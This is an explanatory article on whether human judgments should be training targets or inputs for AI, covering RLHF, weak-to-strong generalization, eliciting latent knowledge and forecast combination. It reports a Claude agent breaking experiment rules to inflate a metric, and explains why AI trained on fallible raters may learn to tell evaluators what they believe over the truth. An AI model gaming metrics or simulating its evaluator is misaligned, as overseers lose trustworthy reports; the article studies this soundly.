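# Human judgment as a training target or as an input: which keeps the human signal when AI is more accurate than people

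## What is the difference between training on human judgments and using them as inputs?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and most of its methods rely on human judgments. People rate, rank or correct a system's outputs, and developers use the results to change the system. Developers can train a model to reproduce the judgments, so that the right answer is whatever people would say. Or they can give the model the judgments as one of its inputs and use something else to define the right answer. The choice matters most where the model is already more accurate than the people judging it.

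Fact-checking is one such task. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared an AI fact-checker with people on the same 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given users. A typical item, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen "act as fertilizers for algae". The AI splits a sentence into factual claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, took the majority verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the AI's confidence. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual online crowd workers were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of the about five workers who rated each sentence was right on 80.6%.

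"Right" here means matching the majority verdict of three other people from a pool with special training in fact-checking. Those verdicts are also human judgments, but they came from different and better-prepared people, so they can serve as an *outcome label*, a record of what turned out to be true that was obtained independently of the judgment being tested.

Suppose a company owns this fact-checker, employs this crowd and wants the most accurate verdicts possible. What should it do with the crowd's ratings?

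### Ratings as the target

A *target design* trains the fact-checker on the crowd's ratings. The model's input is the sentence plus the search results, and the label is the crowd's rating. The loss measures how far the model's output is from the label, and training adjusts the model to make the average loss small. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. If the model puts 80% on "accurate" and 20% on "inaccurate", the loss is −ln 0.8, about 0.22, when the crowd chose "accurate", and −ln 0.2, about 1.61, when the crowd chose "inaccurate". The loss doesn't depend on whether the sentence is true, so when the crowd is wrong, a model that is right gets a larger loss than one that agrees with the crowd, and training pushes it toward the crowd's mistake.

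DeepMind's fact-checker was itself trained with human judgments as the target, though they came from raters more skilled than the crowd. The team fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Pro on fact-checks that these raters had written out step by step. The raters also compared pairs of fact-checks, and the team used their choices to train a *reward model*, which gives each output a single score for how much people would like it.

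Reward models of this kind go back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, then trained the agent to score highly on it. This process of collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing against it is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it made the first ChatGPT possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists preference training as one of three methods that developers apply after a model's initial training, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions.

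The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^−1), or a 73% chance that the rater picks A. If the rater picks A, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31; if the rater picks B, it is about 1.31. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores to minimize the total loss over all recorded choices. If 73 of 100 raters had picked A, a gap of about 1 would fit best. Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing, because the formula uses only the gap. That is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing a reward model on comparisons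 it has not seen and warns against reading its raw score as an absolute measure of value.

The formula rests on assumptions that often fail, including two listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026): that one number can capture a preference, and that it doesn't matter who is rating. In the example, 100 people who each lean slightly toward A produce the same gap as a crowd of 73 firm supporters of A and 27 firm supporters of B. The scores also track approval, and Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) stress in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model can exploit any difference between what is good and what people rate as good.

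### Ratings as an input

The company could instead leave the fact-checker as it is and treat each crowd rating as a clue. In this *input design*, the human judgment is one of the system's inputs, and something else defines the right answer, here the verdicts of the specially trained fact-checkers. A human judgment helps only if it carries some *human signal*, meaning information about the right answer that the model does not already have. One source is *private information*, something a person knows about a case that is not in the model's inputs. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who has cared for a patient for years, working beside a medical AI that draws on millions of publications and records.

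The most direct way to use a judgment as an input is to make it a *feature*, one of the numbers that a model computes with. A small second model, the combiner, takes the fact-checker's probabilities and the crowd's rating, and learns from sentences with known answers how much weight to give each. One project found supernovae this way, by combining volunteers' classifications of telescope images with those of a neural network. However, a bare label is a poor feature because a rater who is 55% sure and a rater who is 95% sure can give the same one. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, even an ideal combiner cannot make up for that loss. A feature can also be a fact about the user instead of a judgment. In *User Studies in Human-Feature-Integration*, Li, Lefebvre and colleagues study systems that collect a few extra facts from each user about themselves and use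 those in the prediction.

A judgment can also serve as a *prior*, the probability from which a calculation starts before it takes in new evidence. Suppose an editor estimates that four in five of a chatbot's sentences about medicine are accurate, which is odds of 4 to 1. The model then finds material that would be three times as likely to turn up if a given sentence were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, changes the odds to 4 to 3, a 57% chance that the sentence is accurate. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan and colleagues, 2021) reverses these roles. The model supplies the prior and the person's label is the evidence, weighted by a table of that person's past errors. Suppose a rater calls 80% of accurate sentences accurate, but also 30% of inaccurate ones. If the model gives a sentence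 a 60% chance of being accurate and the rater marks it "inaccurate", the combined probability is 30%. If the model had started at 95%, the same label would have lowered the probability only to 84%. The calculation assumes that, among accurate sentences and among inaccurate ones, the rater's errors are unrelated to the model's output.

A third option with a language model is to put the judgment in the prompt as *context*. The prompt might contain the sentence, the search results and a note that four of five raters marked the sentence inaccurate, one of them because the cited page is out of date. Nobody sets a weight for the note, so its effect on the verdict depends on what the model learned in earlier training. The judgment can also be general. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes constitutional AI as a method in which people write principles and a language model applies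 them to particular outputs. Developers then train on the resulting rankings, so a single system can use both designs, one after the other.

The last form treats judgments as evidence about a *latent variable*, a quantity that can't be observed directly and must be inferred. Without specially trained fact-checkers, the truth of each sentence would be such a quantity, and the crowd's ratings would be error-prone measurements of it. *AtC* does this for assessments that have no verifiable answer. It merges many people's comparisons into one ranking, allowing for how reliable each person is, and then adjusts a model's scores to fit that ranking. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) also models what the evaluator believes. If a rater approves an answer because she wrongly believes that the study it cites exists, her approval is good evidence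 that she values real sources, but not that the answer is good.

A reward model already treats human judgments as evidence of something unobserved. Christiano and colleagues call the reward a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments", and they allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%. But the two methods differ in the kinds of error they can represent. An allowance for random answers covers accidental mistakes, but not a rater who is confidently and predictably wrong. When judgments are the training target, her choices go into the scores as if they were correct.

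Jain and colleagues used *routing*, which is not one of these four forms and sends each case either to the model or to people. They took the crowd's majority verdict when the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, and the AI's verdict otherwise. On the 280 sentences sent to the crowd, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd 71.3%. Accuracy over the whole set rose to 89.3%, an example of *complementarity*, in which people and a model together are more accurate than either alone. But routing ignores the AI's verdicts on the 280 sentences and the crowd's on the other 1,638. *PLACO* (2026) argues for combining judgments instead when the people are fallible and costly to consult.

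### What each design costs

A target design needs human judgments only during training. Christiano and colleagues used between 30 minutes and five hours of raters' time per experiment, covering less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and from then on the reward model replaced the raters. A feature or context design needs a fresh judgment for every new case. DeepMind's crowd produced about 25 ratings an hour, so collecting 5.5 ratings for each of 1,918 sentences would take roughly 420 hours, and the next 1,918 sentences would take as long again. Sending only the 280 doubtful sentences to raters would take about 60 hours.

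A combiner also needs outcome labels to learn its weights. A table of a rater's past errors needs them too. A prior needs fewer human judgments, because one judgment can cover a whole class of cases. A judgment in a prompt works without outcome labels, but then nobody can check whether the model gives it sensible weight. Latent-variable methods replace the missing labels with assumptions about how people err, and usually need several people to judge the same cases.

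Much of the appeal of training on human judgments is that it can be done where outcome labels do not exist. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* states, "Preferences are what we reach for when there is no right answer."

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

When a human judgment is an input, the person is in effect one more predictor, so the terms for combining predictors apply. An *ensemble* is a prediction made by combining several predictors. *TaiJi* (2026), for instance, merges the output of several global weather models, none of which is best for every region, season and forecast length. *Stacking* means learning from outcome labels how much weight to give each member of an ensemble. It uses cases that the members did not see in training, because a predictor looks better than it is on cases it has memorized. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026) trained three further algorithms using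 the predictions of many submitted models as features.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. A calibrated fact-checker is right on about 90% of the sentences where it is 90% confident. Calibration alone does not make a rater useful. If 80% of all sentences are accurate, a rater who answers "80%" every time is perfectly calibrated over the whole set but does not distinguish accurate sentences from inaccurate ones.

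*Random error* averages out over many judgments. A radiologist who reads the same scan twice and reaches two different conclusions has made at least one such error. *Systematic error* recurs in the same kind of case, and more judgments do not remove it. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a widely used mushroom dataset whose makers put every species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. Any mistakes this introduced are in the same direction, with edible species labelled poisonous. *Error correlation* is the degree to which two predictors err on the same cases and in the same direction, as when a rater and an AI both rely on the same mistaken web page.

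If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time, with independent errors and equally hard sentences, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The crowd's actual majority was right 80.6% of the time. Uneven numbers of raters and the rule for ties may explain some of the shortfall, but most of it is presumably error that the raters share, which hiring more raters would not reduce.

### Information and authority

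People may want to keep human judgment in an AI system for the information it contains, or to give the people making the judgments a say. Coyne distinguishes between someone who offers evidence, which gives others a reason to *believe* something because of what she says, and someone with authority, who gives them a reason to *act* because of who she is.

One way to distinguish training on human judgments from using them as inputs is to imagine a model that predicts a person's judgment perfectly. If a fact-checker was useful because she knew that a certain study had been retracted, and the model can predict her answer, asking her adds nothing. But even a perfect forecast of an election's result would not entitle anyone to cancel the vote.

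The choice between the target design and the input design does not determine whether people keep authority or only supply information. In a target design the labels set the standard, but the labelers may have no say in it. With InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the authority was OpenAI's. Coyne quotes the company's researchers, who wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences" and tended to reject labelers who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

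The same confusion can arise over questions of value. Jain and colleagues wrote that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. Bridgers later conceded in an online discussion that "accuracy" may mislead here, and suggested saying that "humans are definitionally the source of information about human values". This is better, but it still describes people as sources of information rather than as authorities. Respondents to an opinion poll are also the source of information about public opinion, but nobody has to act on their answers. Coyne argues that for annotators to have authority, they would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and developers would probably have to agree in advance to follow their decisions.

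## What does a model learn when its training labels are human judgments?

A model trained on human judgments can become more accurate than the people who made them. It also tends to learn the mistakes those people share, and it loses most of what they knew about individual cases. A short calculation shows why these three effects occur together.

### What training does to each kind of error

Suppose the raters in the fact-checking example score how well the evidence supports each sentence, from 0 to 100. Let H be a rater's score, Y the correct score, and X everything the model sees, here the sentence and the search results. The score has three parts:

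H = Y + S(X) + N.

S(X) is the systematic error that raters make on sentences like this one. N is random error, which averages zero whatever X is.

A *least-squares* learner looks for the predictions with the smallest average squared distance from the labels. Take all the cases with the same inputs x, and suppose the model predicts the number c for each of them. The average squared distance is

E[(H − c)² | x] = Var(H | x) + (E[H | x] − c)²,

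where E[H | x] is the average label for those inputs and Var(H | x), the variance, measures how far the labels spread around that average. The choice of c affects only the second term, which is zero when the model predicts the average label:

f(x) = E[H | x] = E[Y | x] + S(x).

With enough data and a flexible enough model, training therefore converges to truth plus systematic error, given the inputs. The random error disappears.

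Suppose sentences that cite a study each deserve a score of 60, but the citation impresses raters, so they give 10 points too many on average. If their random error is typically 15 points, a single rater is off by √(10² + 15²), or about 18 points. The model predicts the average rating, 70, and is off by 10, so it is more accurate than any of the raters even though it was never shown a correct score. More labels would not reveal the remaining error, because unbiased raters would produce the same data if the sentences deserved a 70. To correct the bias, developers need some correct scores or a model of how people err.

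Now suppose that journals have retracted half of the cited studies. The affected sentences deserve a 40 and the others an 80. The raters know about the retractions, but the search results do not mention them. The labels average 50 for the first group and 90 for the second. Nothing in the model's inputs separates the groups, so it predicts 70 for both. That is 30 points too high for the first group and 10 too low for the second, a typical error of about 22 points, while the raters' is still 18. The model has learned how retractions affect scores on average, but its predictions have lost the human signal, which was the raters' knowledge about each particular sentence.

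With yes-or-no labels and the logarithmic loss, the model similarly converges to the share of raters who say yes. If 70% of raters recognize a certain kind of accurate sentence as accurate, the model learns to predict 70%, and if it has to choose, it answers "accurate" every time. It is then always right about these sentences, while a single rater is right 70% of the time. But if 70% of raters mistake a certain kind of false sentence for an accurate one, the model labels every sentence of that kind accurate.

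### Weak teachers and stronger students

The calculation assumes unlimited data. Real training stops well before that, and it starts from a pretrained model that has already learned a great deal from text. If such a model learns the truth more easily than the raters' systematic errors, it may finish training without learning some of those errors.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested this without a superhuman model by using small models in place of people. They first fine-tuned a small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels. The teacher then labeled new examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could perform. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about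 ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest.

Burns and colleagues call the result weak-to-strong generalization when the student becomes more accurate than its teacher. They measure it by the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct labels. A student that reproduces its teacher perfectly, mistakes included, gets a PGR of 0. A student that reaches the ceiling gets 1. For a worked case, Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used GPT-2 to teach a model with 14 billion parameters to judge answers to science questions. The teacher was right 64.7% of the time, the student 77.9% and the ceiling model 93.4%. The student gained 13.2 of a possible 28.7 points, a PGR of 46%.

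Students in the OpenAI experiments almost always beat their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. On 22 standard language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, PGR was above 20% even with very weak teachers and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the weakest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. With a given chess teacher, larger students recovered less of the gap, which is a problem if the aim is to supervise ever stronger models.

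The third task, reward modeling on people's choices between ChatGPT answers, is the closest to how developers align models today. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Unlike in the other tasks, the labels for the ceiling model were themselves human preferences, so even a PGR of 1 would mean only that the student predicts people's choices as well as a model of its size can.

EleutherAI, a group that researches open-source models, offers an explanation for why students beat their teachers. The training labels are better evidence of the teacher's habits than of the truth, since those habits produced them. But pretraining has already biased the student toward the truth, and a limited amount of training does not fully overcome that bias. So the student does well partly because it fits its labels imperfectly. Burns and colleagues did find that some students became less accurate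 toward the end of training as they began to fit the teacher's errors, moving toward the limit in the least-squares calculation.

### Letting the student disagree

One remedy is to change the loss so that the student can keep some of its own answers. Burns and colleagues added a *confidence loss*, which replaces the teacher's label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

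The weight α is usually 0.5. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 40% chance of being correct and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary training would pull the student toward 40%. Here, the student's 90% rounds to 1, so the new target is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1, or 70%. This lowers the student's confidence but keeps it above 50%. With this weight and a rounding threshold of 50%, no single label can set a target on the other side of 50% from the student's current answer.

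With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training for small students, and on some datasets it helped little or lowered performance. This is expected because the loss reinforces whatever the student is confident about, including its mistakes. For chess, the best method was a chain in which each model taught a slightly larger one.

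EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with openly available models, using one with half a billion parameters to teach one with 8 billion. The student beat its teacher on 21 of 25 datasets, and on the other four every model was already nearly perfect. The group tried to increase the gain by relabeling the data with the trained student, dropping the labels that looked most doubtful, and using several other loss functions, but these attempts mostly failed. The confidence loss beat the ordinary one on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. It had also done little for models of this size in the OpenAI experiments.

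Lang and colleagues, at Alibaba, made the student's independence more selective. They trained the student to predict whether it could answer a question correctly, using questions from another dataset with known answers. Where the predicted chance was above 80%, the student learned from its own answer. Elsewhere it learned from the teacher's label, adjusted toward the labels of similar questions. The PGRs with GPT-2 as the teacher were:

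| Training method | Science questions | Yes/no reading questions | Commonsense reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's labels only | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| Confidence loss | 61% | −11% | 27% |
| Selective labels | 65% | 15% | 35% |

The negative number means the student did worse than its teacher. The selective method did best on all three datasets, though it closed less than half of the gap on the yes/no questions. It also depends on the student's ability to predict which questions it will answer correctly, and that ability did not carry over to every kind of question. After training on school science questions, the predictor was no better than chance at identifying which math word problems the model would get right.

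Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, use a small network to estimate the chance that a weak teacher's answer is correct. The estimate is based on the teacher's internal activations, the numbers the teacher computes while producing the answer. The student then trains only on the labels with the highest estimates. On general-knowledge questions, these filtered labels worked about as well as correct ones in five of eight combinations of teacher and student, better in one and worse in two. In chess, the results depended heavily on the model family. One student with 13 billion parameters solved 41.5% of the puzzles after training on filtered labels, compared with 54.5% after training on correct ones.

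Their figures also show a weakness of PGR. In one of the general-knowledge experiments, the teacher scored 52.6%, and the student scored 79.4% before any training and 87.0% after training on correct labels. The formula above gives the untrained student a PGR of 78%, even though it had learned nothing from the teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure gains from the untrained student's score instead, so their recovery rates are not comparable with PGR. By their measure, training on unfiltered labels recovered 87% of the possible gain in this experiment, and training on filtered labels recovered all of it.

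Automated research has since pushed PGR close to its maximum on small models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two human researchers spent a week tuning existing methods on a pair of open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days inventing and testing their own methods and reached 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on new math tasks and 0.47 on coding tasks. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model. Anthropic tried only one method in that trial, and suggests that the simple scoring it used may explain the result.

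In one disqualified entry, a Claude agent working on the math tasks noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer and skipped the teacher. This broke the experiment's rules, but it raised PGR, which rewards accuracy whether or not it came from the teacher. A high PGR therefore indicates that the student is accurate, but it is weak evidence that training preserved what the teacher knew.

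These results also leave open how well the methods would work with human teachers. People have no activations for a trust function to use. Their errors may also be easier to learn than a small model's, because language models are pretrained largely on text that people wrote, which includes their mistakes. All of these researchers could also check their students against correct answers. EleutherAI points out that even a model that happens to generalize well needs to be checked against something more reliable than the labels it was trained on.

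### Learning to predict the evaluator

Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or incorrect, and a model learns from the labels. The model might learn to judge whether programs are correct, or it might learn to predict what the engineer would say. These two skills give the same answers on programs the engineer understands, but different answers when a program has a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, which is when the model's help would be most useful.

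Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and named it *eliciting latent knowledge*. A fact is latent if it is hidden from the people asking, even if the AI can observe it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). Their diagram of causes and effects contains the fact in question, what the AI observes, its answer, the evaluator's verdict and the reward. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the verdict and 0 otherwise. An answer is *honest* if it is the most probable one under the AI's own model of the world. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the answer the evaluator would consider true.

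Their first theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. The expected reward for an answer is the probability that the evaluator gives the same one, so the best policy is always to give the evaluator's most probable verdict. Suppose the engineer approves 70% of programs with a certain kind of bug, and the AI can recognize the bug. Answering "incorrect" earns an average reward of 0.3 and answering "correct" earns 0.7, so an AI that maximizes reward gives the false answer. If the engineer instead got a random 10% of programs wrong, the true answer would earn 0.9, and the AI would give it. Friedl and colleagues conclude that if an evaluator's mistakes are learnable in this sense, *every* fully capable AI is an evaluation simulator. As in the least-squares calculation, the model learns to reproduce systematic errors but not random ones.

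The second theorem assumes a perfect evaluator during training. Perhaps the developers use only short programs, which the engineer always judges correctly. Consider two goals that the AI could acquire:

- give the answer that is most probably true;
- give the answer that the engineer would give.

On short programs, both goals call for the same answers and earn the same reward, so an AI that always pursues the second goal looks perfect throughout training. On long programs, the engineer sometimes misses a bug, and then this AI gives the wrong answer. If the training method selects only for performance in training, it may produce an AI with either goal. So correct feedback alone cannot guarantee honesty if the evaluator would be wrong in any situation outside training.

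The proof makes several simplifying assumptions. The AI and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so a question means the same thing to both. The AI is never mistaken about what it directly observes. It answers each question with a single best guess about one fact, not a probability. "Fully capable" means giving the best possible answers under every relevant change of circumstances, which no real system does. The first theorem also requires that the answer affect only the reward. Most of these assumptions make the developers' task easier than it is in practice, so dropping them is unlikely to restore the guarantee.

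The assumption of indifference is more open to question. Training methods favor some solutions over others, and the weak-to-strong experiments suggest that pretrained models often lean toward the truth. But Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce either AI. A lean toward the truth would therefore give no guarantee unless developers could establish that it holds on the questions they cannot check.

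The theorem does not show that training on human feedback will produce an evaluation simulator, or even that it probably will. It also covers only training that depends on the AI's behavior. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, to give feedback on what the model represents as true as well as on its answers. Better instruments can also make hidden facts observable. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in 1846.

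These theorems also apply to evaluators that aren't people. For example, an automatic test that misses some bugs would create the same problem. So replacing human labels with outcome labels helps only to the extent that the outcome labels are correct, including in cases unlike those used for training.

### Scoring a model against people it may outperform

Human judgments often set the standard in tests as well as in training. If people wrote a test's answer key and it contains errors, a model loses points wherever it is right and the key is wrong. With 50 questions and five errors in the key, a perfect solver scores 90%, while a solver that matches the key, including its errors, scores 100%.

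For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, who supplied the answers. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. Several answers from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, looked wrong at first. The researchers went back to the experts and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and in each of these cases the corrected solution agreed with the model's. The model's final score was 49 out of 50. The remaining problem asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and its solution involved some play on the wording of the question. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a similar discovery in its subtitle, which says that "expert re-grading reveals broken evaluations".

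The physicists could settle these disagreements by redoing the calculations. Their original solutions were human judgments, but the rechecked ones were much closer to outcome labels. Rechecking disagreements still cannot uncover a problem on which the expert and the model made the same mistake.

Judgments about which research is worth doing are much harder to recheck. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, each scored at least two points apart by a researcher who reported strong confidence. Other researchers' scores agree with these labels 77% of the time. The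 best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did not differ clearly from chance.

When a model disagrees with a label, the model may lack judgment, or the researcher may have missed something. The researchers' discussions show that some labels could well be wrong. About 17% of their disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone did not know of relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new settings. In 21%, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, and it is unclear that either side was mistaken.

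But random errors in the labels cannot explain a score of 60%. Suppose that each pair has a right answer and that any two experts err independently and equally often. If two experts agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time, because 0.87² + 0.13² is about 0.77. A perfect judge would then agree with about 87% of the labels. A model that agrees with 60% of them would be right on only about 64% of the pairs, well below the experts' 87%.

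The calculation fails if the experts share errors, as they might, since all ten came from one fellowship program and one research center. In an early version of the data, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion, counting judgments of any confidence. Keeping only confident judgments made after discussion raised this to 68%, which suggests that discussion and filtering removed a good deal of random error. But they do not solve the problem of shared errors, because selecting for agreement keeps any mistake that everyone makes. In principle, a model with better judgment than all ten researchers could therefore score badly.

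There is direct evidence that at least some of the disagreement is error by the models. Swapping the order of two proposals changed models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points, although the order has no bearing on which proposal is better. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which the instructions told them not to focus on. Baig and colleagues found that hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on 18 pairs of proposals written for the same question. The order effect is a fault, and the focus on the question is a failure to follow instructions, whether or not the researchers' preferences are correct.

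*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses a whole research community as its standard. AI agents read a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and write research proposals, and the benchmark measures how closely these match the papers the field published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the agents fell well short, but an agent would also lose points for proposing a valuable direction that nobody had taken. Chandra and colleagues similarly report that, in their experience, agents working in physics do not yet have "the same 'taste' in problems" as people. They could show that the experts were wrong about a calculation, but to show that experts were wrong about a research direction, someone would have to carry out the neglected project and see the results.

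## When does a less accurate human judgment still improve a better model?

A person can be wrong more often than a model and still be right in some of the cases where the model is wrong. Whether the person's judgment can improve the model's predictions depends on the typical size of each one's errors and how strongly those errors are correlated. For numerical estimates, a short formula gives the answer.

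### The best weighted average

J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published the formula in 1969. Their example, which *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces, combined two statistical forecasts of the miles that airline passengers flew in 1953. The same formula can combine a model's forecast with a person's.

Suppose both forecast tomorrow's temperature, and neither is too high or too low on average. Let σm be the spread of the model's errors and σh the spread of the person's. The spread is the standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical miss. The error correlation, ρ, runs from −1 to 1. If the person's forecast gets weight w and the model's gets 1 − w, the average squared error of the combination is

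V(w) = w²σh² + (1 − w)²σm² + 2w(1 − w)ρσmσh.

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point is at

w* = (σm² − ρσmσh) / (σm² + σh² − 2ρσmσh),

where the squared error is

V* = σm²σh²(1 − ρ²) / (σm² + σh² − 2ρσmσh).

The table applies the formulas to a person who typically misses by 2 degrees.

| Model's error spread | Error correlation | Person's best weight | Squared error, model alone | Squared error, combined |
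|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.143 | 1 | 0.914 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.249 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.077 | 0.25 | 0.231 |

When the model's error is 1 degree, the best forecast lies one seventh of the way from the model's forecast to the person's, and squared error falls by 8.6%. If the model's error drops to half a degree and the correlation stays at 0.2, the best forecast lies only one seventy-seventh of the way, and squared error barely falls.

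A person can improve a model's estimate more than a second, more accurate model would. Suppose another model is exactly as accurate as the 1-degree model, but their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Combining the two models lowers squared error from 1 to 0.95, a smaller gain than the person provides, even though her errors are twice as large. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, likewise notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one.

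### Negative weights

In the last row of the table, the person's weight is minus one thirteenth, so the best forecast moves away from hers. If the model forecasts 20 degrees and she forecasts 24, the combined forecast is about 19.7.

A negative weight on the human forecast makes sense if the forecaster and the model share a source of error. Suppose both use readings from a weather station beside a warm wall, and the forecaster relies on them more heavily than the model does. When her forecast is well above the model's, the station is probably reading high, and it has probably pulled the model's forecast up a little too. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) explain negative weights this way in *Too similar to combine*. If both forecasts miss on the same side, the truth lies outside the range between them, and the size of the gap helps to estimate how far outside.

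The person's weight turns negative when ρ is greater than σm/σh, which is 0.25 for the half-degree model. At exactly 0.25 the best weight is zero, as would happen, for example, if she copied the model's forecast and added unrelated mistakes of her own. Above 0.25 her judgment becomes useful again, because moving the model's forecast away from hers reduces the expected squared error. A method that forbids negative weights would discard this information, giving her zero weight in the last row and leaving the squared error at 0.25.

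*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) argues that a second reasoner reduces error "only insofar as it fails differently from the first", meaning through different mechanisms and on different cases. It proposes that hospitals measure how far their doctors' failures overlap with an AI tool's before deploying the tool. Measuring this overlap is a good idea, but the principle is too strong for numerical estimates. The person with the warm weather station fails through the same mechanism as the model and on the same days, yet her forecasts still help anyone who knows how the two sets of errors relate.

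### The general condition

The combination does not have to be a weighted average, and the person does not have to be unbiased. Let Y be the outcome, M the model's prediction and H the human judgment. By squared error, the judgment can improve on the best use of M alone if, in at least some cases,

E[Y | M, H] ≠ E[Y | M].

A human judgment can improve a model's prediction if it adds information about the outcome that the model's prediction lacks. The possible gain is the average squared difference between the best prediction using both and the best prediction using the model alone. The person doesn't have to be accurate. A rater who always scores sentences 10 points too high can be as useful as an unbiased one, because the system that combines the human and model predictions can subtract the 10 points.

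*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) proves a version of this for a person deciding whether to use an AI's predictions. If she knows how the AI's predictions relate to the truth and to her own, they help whenever the part of them that she can't predict from her own is correlated with the truth. If she doesn't know how good the AI is, the condition is stricter. She can count on a gain from moving her prediction toward the AI's if her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. If they are positively correlated, the AI must be accurate enough, and her own errors large enough, to make up for that correlation.

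The same mathematics applies with the roles reversed. A company that has an accurate model but does not know how good its raters are can safely shift the model's judgments toward theirs only if the raters' errors overlap little with the model's. As the model improves, the company can tolerate less overlap.

### Learning the weights

Nobody knows σm, σh and ρ in advance, so developers usually learn the weights by stacking, which goes back to Wolpert's *Stacked Generalization* of 1992. Its usual form has five steps:

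1. Set one case aside and train each predictor on the others.
2. Record each predictor's guess for the case set aside.
3. Repeat until every case has guesses from predictors that did not train on it.
4. Train a combiner with these guesses as inputs and the known outcomes as labels.
5. Retrain the predictors on all the cases. For a new case, feed their guesses to the combiner.

Wolpert's example has five cases, each consisting of three numbers and their sum. Two predictors train on four cases and guess the sum for the fifth. Repeating this with each case left out in turn gives the combiner five training examples, each with two guesses and the correct sum.

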